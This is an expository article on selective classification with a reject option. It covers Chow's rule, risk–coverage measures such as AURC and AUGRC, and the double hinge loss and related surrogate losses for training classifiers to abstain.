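# Classifiers That Can Abstain: Surrogate Losses, Deep Selective Prediction and Their Reliability Under Distribution Shift

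## What is a reject option, and how is an abstaining classifier scored?

In classification with a reject option, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes) may return no label for an input it is likely to get wrong. This branch of machine learning is also called selective classification or learning with abstention. The idea is nearly as old as automatic pattern recognition. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a smudged one. Reject options are now also used in medical imaging and other fields where a person can handle the rejected inputs.

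Engineers build classifiers that can abstain in two ways. They can include a penalty for abstaining in the training objective, so that the classifier learns when to abstain. Or they can train an ordinary classifier and reject every input on which some measure of its confidence falls below a threshold, which takes almost no extra work. Whether training for rejection works better than using a threshold is a long-running question in the field. A practical concern is whether the abstentions still catch errors under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the data used to train and tune the classifier. Answering either question requires knowing when abstaining is the right choice and how to score a classifier that sometimes gives no answer.

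### When abstaining is the cheaper choice

A classifier with a reject option that examines tumour scans has three possible outputs: "malignant", "benign" and no label, in which case the patient goes on to further tests. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, use tumour diagnosis as their example of a decision worth withholding. They assign a loss of 0 to a correct label, 1 to a wrong label and d, the rejection cost, to an abstention. In a hospital, someone has to set d beforehand to reflect the burden of additional tests, and perhaps of delayed treatment, relative to a misdiagnosis.

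The best rule follows from comparing expected costs. Write p for the probability of the most probable class, given the input. Naming that class costs 1 − p on average, because 1 − p is the chance that the label is wrong, and naming a less probable class costs more. Abstaining costs d whatever the truth turns out to be. Answering is therefore cheaper exactly when 1 − p < d, that is, when

p > 1 − d.

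Chow's rule is to answer only when the most likely label has a probability above 1 − d, where d is the loss for abstaining and a wrong answer has a loss of 1. With d = 0.1, a tumour classifier needs a probability above 0.9 to label a scan. A scan that is malignant with probability 0.97 is labelled malignant, and one with probability 0.04 is labelled benign, since it is benign with probability 0.96. A scan with probability 0.70 goes to further tests, because calling it malignant has an expected loss of 0.30, three times the loss for abstaining.

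With two classes, abstaining can reduce the expected loss only if d is below 1/2. The more probable class always has a probability of at least 1/2, so predicting it has an expected loss of at most 1/2. If d exceeds 1/2, abstaining is always worse than predicting, and if d is exactly 1/2, abstaining matches predicting only on inputs where the classes are equally likely. Work on two classes therefore takes d between 0 and 1/2. With K classes, the largest probability can be as low as 1/K, so abstaining can be useful for d up to 1 − 1/K, which is 0.9 for ten classes.

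Bartlett and Wegkamp also interpret d as the largest chance of error one is willing to tolerate on a single input. This interpretation helps explain a result in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which shows that an optimal system's error rate follows directly from its rejection rates. Under Chow's rule, inputs on the border between answer and abstention have a chance of error of exactly d. Lowering d slightly moves those inputs to the rejected side, so each further rejection removes d errors on average. Adding up these changes over all thresholds gives the error rate without the need to count errors. The first rejections remove inputs on which the classifier does little better than chance, and later ones give up more and more correct answers for each error they avoid.

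All this assumes that p is the true probability. In practice p is an estimate, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the estimates contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class. Much of the later research tries to address the same weakness.

### A cost, a coverage or an error limit

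Few users can say how harmful an abstention is relative to an error, but many know how many cases their specialists have time to review or what error rate a regulator would accept. These requirements can be expressed precisely using coverage, the share of inputs the classifier answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answered inputs.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, compare three ways to state the problem. The cost-based model fixes d and minimises the total expected cost. The bounded-improvement model maximises coverage subject to a limit on selective risk, and the bounded-abstention model minimises selective risk subject to a minimum coverage. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of optimal strategy. If a classifier answers one group of inputs and rejects an equally large group with a lower chance of error,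 swapping the two groups lowers selective risk without changing coverage, so the original choice cannot have been optimal. Every optimal strategy therefore ranks inputs by their chance of error and rejects those above a threshold, which the three models set in different ways.

The choice still matters to the people being classified. A rejection cost of 0.05 limits the risk to each patient, since nobody gets a label that has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. A 5% limit on selective risk applies only to the average, so a patient with a 12% chance of misdiagnosis may get a label if enough easy cases hold the average down. A coverage target doesn't limit errors, but it suits a clinic with a fixed number of specialists. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends limiting the abstention rate when nobody can assign a cost to an abstention and the bottleneck is how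 fast people can process rejected inputs. Chow had already treated that case in 1957, alongside the version with costs.

### From the rule to a trainable classifier

The average loss of a classifier that can abstain, counting 1 for each error and d for each abstention, is hard to minimise directly. It is a step function of the classifier's output, flat except where it jumps, so it gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Researchers instead minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother function that stands in for the true one. They usually want the surrogate to be convex, or bowl-shaped, so that the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Bartlett and Wegkamp built a convex surrogate for two classes from straight-line pieces, now known as the double hinge loss.

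A surrogate loss is useful only if minimising it also solves the original problem. It is Bayes-consistent if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the expected true loss. For rejection, this means that training an unrestricted model on unlimited data produces Chow's rule. But a real model can represent only some functions. An H-consistency bound accounts for this by limiting the excess true loss in terms of the excess surrogate loss within a given set of models H.

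An ordinary neural network can abstain without being trained on a special loss if a threshold is applied to its confidence. The last layer of the network produces one raw score for each class, the logits z₁, …, z_K. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1 by dividing exp(z_k), for each class k, by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of these values, here 0.67, is the softmax confidence. At d = 0.1, with a threshold of 0.9, the classifier would abstain. Cattelan and Silva (2023) note in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that this threshold would be Chow's rule, and therefore optimal, if the softmax values were the true class probabilities.

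A classifier is calibrated if 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. The usual test groups predictions into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and averages the differences. *ShiftGuard* (2026), an evaluation of image classifiers that can abstain, uses 15 bins and reports the result separately from its ranking measures. This separation makes sense because setting a threshold from a cost requires calibrated probabilities, whereas meeting a coverage target only requires ranking the predictions correctly.

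### Ten predictions and their scores

Each threshold gives a different coverage and selective risk, so a single error rate cannot describe an abstaining classifier. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, start from the risk–coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. They drew it for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The network misclassified about 29% of the test images when it classified all of them, and about 6% of the remaining images when it rejected the half it was less confident about.

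In this example, a classifier makes ten test predictions, ranked from highest to lowest by confidence score, the number it compares with its threshold. The predictions at ranks 4, 9 and 10 are wrong. Accepting the top k predictions gives a coverage of k/10. The table compares the selective risk at each coverage with that of a perfect ordering, which puts the three errors last. The last column shows the number of accepted errors divided by all ten inputs.

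| Rank k | Prediction | Selective risk at coverage k/10 | Selective risk, perfect ordering | Accepted errors ÷ all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.250 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | right | 0.200 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 6 | right | 0.167 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 7 | right | 0.143 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | right | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
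| 10 | wrong | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.3 |
| Average | | 0.141 | 0.065 | 0.100 |

The average of the third column, 0.141, is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). Lower is better. When several predictions share the same confidence, their order is arbitrary, so *ShiftGuard* takes the expected risk over random orders within the tied group.

No confidence score could reduce this classifier's AURC to zero, because it makes three errors and must accept them all at full coverage. The lowest possible AURC is 0.065, which the perfect ordering achieves. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) expresses the same limit in terms of accuracy. A classifier with overall accuracy a can reach a selective accuracy of 1 at any coverage c up to a, and at most a/c beyond that. With a = 0.7, the maximum at a coverage of 0.8 is 0.875, which the example reaches.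 At a coverage of 0.5, the maximum is 1, but the example reaches only 0.8.

Excess AURC (E-AURC) is the actual AURC minus the perfect AURC, here 0.076, which equals the area between the accuracy ceiling and the accuracy achieved. Geifman and colleagues introduced it to compare confidence scores across different problems. Cattelan and Silva's normalised AURC (NAURC) divides this excess by the excess of a random score. A random score is equally likely to reject right and wrong predictions, so its expected selective risk is 0.3 at every coverage, and NAURC here is 0.076 / (0.300 − 0.065), or 0.32. A value of 0 means a perfect ordering and 1 means no better than chance. The ratio is also called relative AURC, for instance in *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies selective prediction to identifying molecules.

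Error AUROC is the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Three errors and seven correct predictions make 21 such pairs. Three correct predictions rank above the error at rank 4, and all seven rank above the errors at ranks 9 and 10, so 17 of the 21 pairs are in the right order and the error AUROC is about 0.81.

The last column of the table shows the newest of these measures, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve (AUGRC). In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) define generalised risk as the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all inputs, including those the classifier abstains on. AUGRC is the average of this risk over all coverages, which is 0.10 here.

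On small test sets, scores depend noticeably on whether the area is computed as a sum or an integral. For the same ten predictions, using an integral instead of the sum gives a perfect AURC of 0.050 and an AUGRC of 0.085. With thousands of test inputs, the two methods give nearly the same results.

### What the measures hide

Error AUROC does not measure how often the classifier is right. A classifier scores a perfect 1 if its confidence is higher on every correct answer than on every error, whether its accuracy is 30% or 99%. This is not a problem when researchers compare two confidence scores on the same classifier, but training for rejection also changes the classifier. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) warns that error AUROC can then make comparisons unfair, and it recommends AURC.

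AURC has the opposite problem, since it mixes accuracy with ranking. Cattelan and Silva note that an AURC of 0.05 can come from either an ideal confidence score or a worthless one. With a large test set, a classifier that errs on 30% of inputs and ranks them perfectly has an AURC of 0.05, as does one that errs on 5% of inputs and rejects at random.

Subtracting the perfect value removes the influence of accuracy from E-AURC only for perfect rankings, though it was meant to do so for all rankings. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), a comparison of 523 image classifiers, shows that a more accurate model can get a better E-AURC even if its ranking is equally good or worse. For example, on a large test set, a random score has an E-AURC of about 0.25 when the classifier errs on 30% of inputs and about 0.05 when it errs on 5%, although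 both rankings are equally useless. NAURC is 1 in both cases, but it does not show how many errors remain, so a classifier with a good NAURC may still be too inaccurate to use.

Both measures also use the perfect ordering as their reference, which may be unattainable. Rabanser and Papernot point out that this ceiling ignores irreducible noise. If two patients have identical scans and only one of them has cancer, no score computed from the scan can rank the wrong diagnosis below the right one. Part of the excess then comes from the data rather than from flaws in the confidence score.

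Traub and colleagues, most of them at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg, have a more basic objection to AURC, which is that it gives enormous weight to a few confident errors. Selective risk is the probability of an error given that the system has accepted the prediction, and they consider it the right number to tell a patient whose scan was accepted. But AURC averages selective risk over all thresholds, and at low coverage so few predictions are accepted that a single error raises it sharply. Among N predictions, an error at rank t adds 1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N to the sum of the selective risks. In the worked example, the error at rank 4 contributes 0.110 of the total AURC of 0.141, more than three times as much as the errors at ranks 9 and 10 together. If it had been at rank 1, AURC would have more than doubled, to 0.324.

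This weighting can reverse a comparison. Suppose classifier A makes two errors in ten predictions, at ranks 1 and 10, and classifier B makes three, at ranks 4, 5 and 6. B is less accurate and has a lower error AUROC (0.43 against 0.50), but it has a better AURC (0.259 against 0.303), solely because A's most confident prediction is wrong.

With generalised risk the denominator is always N, so an error's weight falls in equal steps from the top rank to the bottom. AUGRC is 0.11 for A and 0.18 for B, in line with both accuracy and ranking. Traub and colleagues derive the general relation for large test sets:

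AUGRC = (1 − error AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²,

where a is again the accuracy. The final term is what remains under a perfect ranking, and the term before it is the price of ranking badly. If either accuracy or error AUROC improves while the other stays fixed, AUGRC falls. That was one of five requirements that they set for a summary measure, and AURC fails it.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and the top three changed on five of the six when they replaced AURC with AUGRC. One reversal, on CIFAR-10, bears on whether training a network to abstain helps. It involves Deep Gamblers, which trains the network with an additional output for abstaining, and a score computed from repeated runs of a network with some of its units randomly switched off. Deep Gamblers was more accurate and ranked its predictions better by confidence, but had the worse AURC.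 Four very confident errors, out of 446, produced the first four peaks in its risk curve. The images behind such errors turned out to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the test labels. Under AUGRC, Deep Gamblers rose from eighth place to third.

The two measures sometimes agree. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) computed both for its own method and a baseline and reached the same conclusions with either. A heavy penalty on confident errors can also be reasonable if a system will only run at low coverage. Traub and colleagues allow for such cases by suggesting computing the area over only the relevant range of coverages. Their argument is convincing for developing methods in general, and a comparison that relies on AURC alone is somewhat suspect when the margin is small.

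Any area under a curve, including AUGRC, averages over thresholds that nobody may want to use. Two curves can cross, so that one classifier is better at a coverage of 0.5 and the other at 0.9. A single classifier's selective risk can also rise as the threshold gets stricter, although one would expect it to fall. In the worked example, it doubles from 0.125 at a coverage of 0.8 to 0.250 at 0.4. *ShiftGuard* therefore reports selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% as well as the area.

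Sample size is a further source of error. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, treat AURC as a weighted average loss and prove that estimates from a test set approach the true value as the set grows. Medical test sets are often small. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses only 917 images of cervical cells, so it reports AURC for each split of the data as well as for the pooled results.

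In their usual form, these measures also count every error as equally bad. In breast screening, a missed cancer is far worse than a false alarm. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* reports that earlier systems, which set aside the scans most likely to be free of cancer, could not cut radiologists' workload considerably without an unacceptable loss of sensitivity, the share of cancers found. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each question its own penalty L for a wrong answer, a gain of 1 for a correct answer, and a penalty C, the same for all questions, for declining a question that has an answer. Answering is then worthwhile when the probability of being right is at least (L − C)/(1 + L). This is Chow's rule with a different d for each question, d = (1 + C)/(1 + L). At C = 2, the minimum probability is 0.5 for a question with L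 = 5 and 0.9 for one with L = 29. A single confidence threshold cannot suit both questions, and a risk–coverage curve that weights all errors equally does not show this problem.

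## How does the double hinge loss train a classifier to reject?

A two-class classifier with a reject option needs only one score per input. Bartlett and Wegkamp's method compares this score, f(x), with a threshold δ. The classifier answers +1 if f(x) > δ, answers −1 if f(x) < −δ, and abstains otherwise. If y is the true label, −1 or +1, the margin z = y·f(x) is positive when the score has the correct sign. The true loss is 0 for a correct answer (z > δ), d for abstaining (−δ ≤ z ≤ δ), and 1 for a wrong answer (z < −δ).

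Finding the score function with the lowest total loss on the training data means choosing which examples to answer correctly, which to reject and which to get wrong. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of examples. Yuan and Wegkamp (2010), in *Classification Methods with Reject Option Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, describe the problem as typically NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a practical amount of time. Using the double hinge loss instead gives a convex problem with the same ideal solution.

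### A loss with three corners

The starting point is the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a gap as possible. Its hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), is zero for margins of 1 or more and rises in a straight line below that. Bartlett and Wegkamp made the line steeper for negative margins:

- φ(z) = 1 − az if z < 0
- φ(z) = 1 − z if 0 ≤ z < 1
- φ(z) = 0 if z ≥ 1

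Here a = (1 − d)/d. At d = 0.2 the slope a is 4, so moving a score further onto the wrong side of zero raises the loss four times as much as moving it the same distance from 1 towards 0. This asymmetry pushes the scores of doubtful inputs towards zero, into the rejection band. At d = 1/2 the slope is 1 and the loss is the ordinary hinge loss.

The proof that this produces Chow's rule takes only a few lines. Write η for the probability that an input x belongs to class +1. A score f then has the expected loss ηφ(f) + (1 − η)φ(−f). Both terms consist of straight pieces, so their sum does too, and it can bend only at −1, 0 and 1. Between 0 and 1, for example, it equals

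η(1 − f) + (1 − η)(1 + af) = 1 + f·(a − (1 + a)η).

Because 1 + a = 1/d, the slope there is (1 − d − η)/d. The same calculation gives the other slopes.

| Score f | Slope of the expected loss |
|---|---|
| below −1 | −aη |
| −1 to 0 | (d − η)/d |
| 0 to 1 | (1 − d − η)/d |
| above 1 | a(1 − η) |

The first slope is never positive and the last is never negative, so the expected loss always has a lowest point between −1 and 1. Its location matches the three cases of Chow's rule. If η is below d, both middle slopes are positive and the lowest point is at −1. If η is above 1 − d, both are negative and the lowest point is at +1. If η is between d and 1 − d, the expected loss falls until the score reaches 0 and then rises, so the lowest point is at 0.

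The double hinge loss works because its expected values at the corners are proportional to the expected costs of the three decisions. The expected loss is η/d at −1, 1 at 0, and (1 − η)/d at +1. Multiplying these by d gives η, d and 1 − η, the expected costs of answering −1, abstaining and answering +1. The table shows the corner values at d = 0.2 for two inputs, together with those of the ordinary hinge loss.

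| η | Loss | f = −1 | f = 0 | f = +1 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | double hinge | 3.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 (reject) |
| 0.9 | double hinge | 4.5 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 (answer) |
| 0.7 | ordinary hinge | 1.4 | 1 | 0.6 | +1 |
| 0.9 | ordinary hinge | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 | +1 |

Chow's rule at d = 0.2 requires a probability above 0.8, so the classifier should reject the first input and answer the second. The ordinary hinge loss gives both inputs the same ideal score, so no threshold can separate them. Wegkamp and Yuan (2011), in *Support vector machines with a reject option*, give this as their reason for changing the loss instead of thresholding an ordinary SVM.

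### From surrogate loss to actual cost

A trained score function only comes close to the ideal one. Bartlett and Wegkamp therefore bound the excess cost, the amount by which a classifier's expected cost exceeds the lowest possible, in terms of its excess surrogate loss:

excess cost ≤ (d/δ) × excess surrogate loss, for 0 < δ ≤ 1/2.

Their Proposition 4 gives this factor inverted, as δ/d, but the proof in the appendix has the correct form, d/δ. For thresholds above 1/2, Yuan and Wegkamp obtain the factor d/(1 − δ), so the guarantee is strongest at δ = 1/2, where the factor is 2d. This threshold is also halfway between the ideal scores for abstaining and answering. A smaller δ means fewer rejections.

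Much of the factor of 2d is a change of units, so a small d makes the bound look tighter than it is. The lowest possible surrogate loss is the lowest possible cost divided by d, so once both are in the same units, the factor is 2 for every d. The bound is useful because it is linear, so halving the excess surrogate loss also halves the bound on the excess cost.

The excess shrinks faster with more training data when fewer inputs are close calls. In ordinary classification, these are inputs with η near 1/2. With a reject option, abstaining is clearly right at η = 1/2, and the close calls are inputs with η near d or 1 − d. Bartlett and Wegkamp's margin condition limits how common they are by requiring that, for some constant c and every t > 0, the probability that η lies within t of d is at most c·t^α, and likewise for 1 − d. A larger exponent α means fewer close calls, and with α = 0 the condition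 excludes nothing. Wegkamp and Yuan note that α is 1 if η has a probability density near d and 1 − d, and infinite if η stays away from both values.

When the learner chooses among a finite set of score functions, the part of the excess surrogate loss that comes from having only n examples shrinks roughly as n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)). Reducing this part tenfold takes about 100 times as much data when α = 0 (an exponent of −1/2), 32 times as much when α = 1 (−2/3), and 10 times as much when α is infinite (−1). The rest of the excess depends on how close the best function in the set comes to the ideal, and more data does not reduce it.

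A low penalty for abstaining may speed up learning even without such a margin condition. *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (2019) reports fast rates once this penalty is slightly lower than the expected penalty for a random guess. Those results concern other learning procedures, so the theory of the double hinge loss still assumes the condition.

### The support vector machine program

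To turn the loss into an optimisation problem, Bartlett and Wegkamp split it into two parts:

φ(z) = max(0, 1 − z) + ((1 − 2d)/d)·max(0, −z).

The first part is the ordinary hinge loss, and the second is a surcharge for scores on the wrong side of zero. At d = 0.2 the surcharge has a weight of 3. As in other SVMs, the score is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, f(x) = Σ wᵢK(xᵢ, x), where the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. Training then means choosing the weights wᵢ and two auxiliary numbers ξᵢ and γᵢ for each example so as to minimise

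(1/n) Σ [ξᵢ + ((1 − 2d)/d)·γᵢ],

subject to

- ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)
- γᵢ ≥ 0 and γᵢ ≥ −yᵢf(xᵢ)
- Σ wᵢwⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ r²

The last constraint keeps the score function from becoming too irregular. At the optimum, ξᵢ and γᵢ equal the two parts of the loss. The problem is convex, so general-purpose software can find its global minimum.

Wegkamp and Yuan replaced the last constraint with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. Training becomes a linear program, and many weights end up at exactly zero, which helps when there are more features than examples. Wegkamp (2007), in *Lasso type classifiers with a reject option*, had already proved an error bound for this version that grows with the number of features the classifier needs, but only logarithmically with the total number. His proof assumed bounded weights and weak correlation between the needed features and the rest. Wegkamp and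 Yuan later removed the first assumption and relaxed the second.

In their simulation, Wegkamp and Yuan used 100 training examples with 200 features, only two of which differed between the classes. At d = 0.25, the SVM with a reject option had a lower average cost over 200 repetitions than an SVM that always answered. Abstaining therefore helped, but a threshold on the ordinary SVM might have worked as well. In a second example, with 200 points in a plane, the trained classifier broadly recovered the ideal decision regions. It differed from them mostly where there were no training points, and there it abstained.

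### Two tangents to the logistic loss

Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, in *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option*, derived a double hinge loss in a different way, which also allows unequal penalties for the two kinds of error. Suppose the penalty is 1 for missing a cancer, 0.2 for a false alarm and 0.1 for abstaining. Answering "benign" has a lower expected penalty than abstaining if the probability of cancer is below p₋ = 0.1/1 = 0.1. Answering "malignant" has a lower expected penalty than abstaining if that probability is above p₊ = 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The classifier should abstain between these thresholds. Their general formulas also let the penalty for abstaining depend on the true class.

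Logistic regression is a standard way to estimate such probabilities. It converts a score f into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−f)) and trains with the loss log(1 + e^(−z)). This loss penalizes inaccurate probabilities everywhere, although a classifier that can abstain only has to determine whether the probability is below p₋, between p₋ and p₊, or above p₊. Grandvalet and colleagues therefore kept the logistic loss at those two points and replaced the rest with straight lines.

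A score corresponds to probability p when f = log(p/(1 − p)). For a positive example, the logistic loss at that score has the value −log p and the slope −(1 − p). Its tangent there is the line

H(p) − (1 − p)·f,

where H(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p) is the binary entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at p = 1/2. The loss for a positive example is the largest of three values: the tangent at p₋, the tangent at p₊, and zero. For a negative example, the tangents are H(p) + p·f. After training, the classifier answers if the score is below log(p₋/(1 − p₋)) or above log(p₊/(1 − p₊)). In the cancer example these thresholds are −2.20 and 0, so the rejection band is not symmetric around zero. Grandvalet and colleagues proved that with a suitable kernel and unlimited data, the cost of this classifier converges to the lowest possible.

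When both errors cost 1 and an abstention costs d, the thresholds are p₋ = d and p₊ = 1 − d. Substituting f = g·H(d)/d then turns the tangent loss into H(d)·φ(g), which is Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss multiplied by a constant. Both methods therefore lead to equivalent score functions, but they use different thresholds. On Bartlett and Wegkamp's scale, the tangent threshold is

δ = d·log((1 − d)/d) / H(d).

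This threshold is about 0.68 at d = 0.1, 0.50 at d = 0.24 and 0.13 at d = 0.45, whereas Bartlett and Wegkamp recommend 0.5 for every d. The difference can matter because real scores also take values between −1, 0 and +1. With unlimited data and an unrestricted score function, all scores would be exactly −1, 0 or +1, and any threshold between 0 and 1 would give the same decisions.

### A test on medical data

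Grandvalet and colleagues compared the two thresholds on four small medical datasets at d = 0.45, a cost they chose to make the thresholds differ. They also tested a plain SVM, trained with the ordinary hinge loss, and set the width of its rejection band by cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out parts of the training data). The table shows averages over ten random splits, with costs per 100 inputs.

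| Data | Rejected, plain SVM (%) | Rejected, δ = 0.5 (%) | Rejected, tangent threshold (%) | Cost, plain SVM | Cost, δ = 0.5 | Cost, tangent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Liver | 3.3 | 34.5 | 7.9 | 28.9 | 30.9 | 28.8 |
| Thyroid | 0.9 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Pima diabetes | 7.5 | 24.3 | 6.9 | 23.7 | 24.7 | 23.1 |

The formula for δ accounts for the difference on the liver data. At d = 0.45, a band that extends to 0.5 is almost four times as wide as one that extends to 0.13, and it rejected 34.5% of the inputs instead of 7.9%. Per 100 patients, the wider band led to 26.6 more rejections and 9.8 fewer errors. The additional rejections were not worthwhile, because each one avoided an average of 0.37 errors but counted as 0.45 errors. Some of the difference may come from tuning, since the researchers tuned the two classifiers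 separately.

The plain SVM did about as well as the tangent version. Their average costs differed by at most 0.6, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 5.4 across the splits. The test was weak because at d = 0.45 an abstention can save at most 0.05 over a random guess. But Grandvalet and colleagues also tried lower rejection costs on the liver and diabetes data and found no significant gain over the plain SVM. They suggested that equal costs favour the plain SVM, which then needs only one threshold, and that unequal costs or larger training sets might show a benefit.

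This result is consistent with the proof that no threshold on the ordinary hinge loss can work, because the proof concerns the ideal score function, which jumps straight from −1 to +1. An SVM trained on a few hundred patients produces a much smoother function, whose scores tend to be closer to zero near the boundary between the classes, where most errors occur. A threshold on these scores can therefore help identify likely errors, although the theory does not guarantee that it will. The double hinge loss has the better theoretical guarantee, but it showed no measurable advantage in this experiment.

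### One training run for each cost

The drawback of the double hinge loss is that its scores give little information about class probabilities. At d = 0.2, inputs with η = 0.25 and η = 0.7 both have an ideal score of 0, although the first probably belongs to class −1 and the second to class +1. A doctor who receives the rejected cases would not learn which class was more likely for each. Grandvalet and colleagues confirm that their loss cannot give consistent estimates of any probability other than p₋ and p₊. They consider this an advantage, because a loss that recovers every probability cannot produce a sparse classifier, which depends on only some of the training examples and therefore needs less memory and computation.

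The slope a also depends on the rejection cost d. If a hospital hires more specialists and d falls from 0.2 to 0.1, a should rise from 4 to 9, which requires retraining the classifier. Changing the threshold δ instead doesn't work, because in the ideal case every δ between 0 and 1 gives the rule for the old cost. The risk–coverage curve of a double hinge classifier is therefore hard to interpret, since it is traced by varying δ and the theory supports only the cost used in training.

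### Smooth losses need the right threshold

Many common losses avoid this limitation. Yuan and Wegkamp asked when a convex loss φ, trained without any reference to rejection, leads to Chow's rule after thresholding. The condition follows from an input with η = 1 − d, where answering +1 and abstaining cost the same. The best score for that input should be exactly δ, so the slope of the expected loss must be zero there: (1 − d)·φ′(δ) = d·φ′(−δ). Rearranged, this is

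φ′(δ) / (φ′(δ) + φ′(−δ)) = d.

Yuan and Wegkamp proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient, provided both derivatives exist and φ′(δ) is negative. For the logistic loss, the left side is 1/(1 + e^δ), which gives δ = log(1/d − 1). The table lists thresholds for several losses.

| Loss | Formula | Correct threshold δ | At d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (1 − z)² | 1 − 2d | 0.60 |
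| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − z)² | 1 − 2d | 0.60 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | ½·log(1/d − 1) | 0.69 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | log(1/d − 1) | 1.39 |
| Ordinary hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | none | none |
| Double hinge | φ(z) above | any value between 0 and 1 | any value between 0 and 1 |

A logistic classifier trained once can handle any rejection cost d, because only the threshold depends on d. For unequal error costs, Yuan and Wegkamp use two thresholds and apply the same condition to each. In theory, then, an ordinary classifier with a threshold can also reach Chow's rule in the ideal case without special training for rejection, if its loss is suitable and the threshold matches the loss.

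The double hinge loss has a stronger bound than the smooth losses in the table, for which the bound on the excess cost is proportional to the square root of the excess surrogate loss. Suppose d = 0.2 and η = 0.79. Abstaining is best, but the score is just above the threshold, so the classifier answers, and the excess cost is 0.01. The excess surrogate loss is 4 × 0.01² = 0.0004 for least squares and 0.025 for the double hinge loss at δ = 1/2. Least squares therefore penalizes this mistake much less.

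This difference holds for piecewise-linear losses in general. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* (2021) proves that every consistent piecewise-linear surrogate has a linear bound. Some linear bound exists for any fixed set of class probabilities, and a piecewise-linear loss has only finitely many sets of best scores, so one constant can cover all class probabilities. *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (2022) adds that surrogates sufficiently far from piecewise-linear cannot have a better bound than the square root. Smoothness alone does not rule out a linear bound, since *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) presents smooth losses that have one for classification without a reject option.

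A better bound does not necessarily mean faster learning. For least squares and the logistic loss, Yuan and Wegkamp show that the sampling part of the excess surrogate loss shrinks roughly as 1/n even without a margin condition. Taking the square root gives n^(−1/2), the same rate as for the double hinge loss at α = 0. The rates also agree for larger α if the set of candidate functions is finite. The linear bound still helps when no candidate comes close to the ideal score function, because the square root magnifies a small shortfall. But the ideal score for the double hinge loss jumps between −1, 0 and +1, while the ideal score for least squares is 2η − 1, which is often smoother and easier to approximate.

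### The double ramp loss

Every convex loss in the table penalises large errors without limit. At d = 0.2, a mislabelled training example with a margin of −10 adds 41 to the double hinge total, as much as 41 examples with a score of zero. *Double Ramp Loss Based Reject Option Classifier* (Manwani, Desai and colleagues, 2013) avoids this with a non-convex loss. As the margin z falls, the loss ramps up from 0 to d(1 + μ) around z = ρ, stays level across the middle of the rejection band, and ramps up again to a maximum of 1 + μ around z = −ρ. The parameter μ, between 0 and 1, sets the width of the ramps, and the loss approaches the true three-valued loss as μ goes to 0. With μ = 1, the mislabelled example from earlier adds at most 2.

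Training determines ρ, the half-width of the rejection band, together with the score function. (A more flexible option is to learn a separate function that decides when to reject, an approach that *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) extends from two classes to many.) Manwani and colleagues write the total loss as one convex function minus another. They repeatedly replace the second function with its tangent at the current solution and solve the resulting convex problem. No step increases the total loss, but the procedure may stop at a local minimum. Examples with very negative margins and examples on the level stretch don't influence the final classifier.

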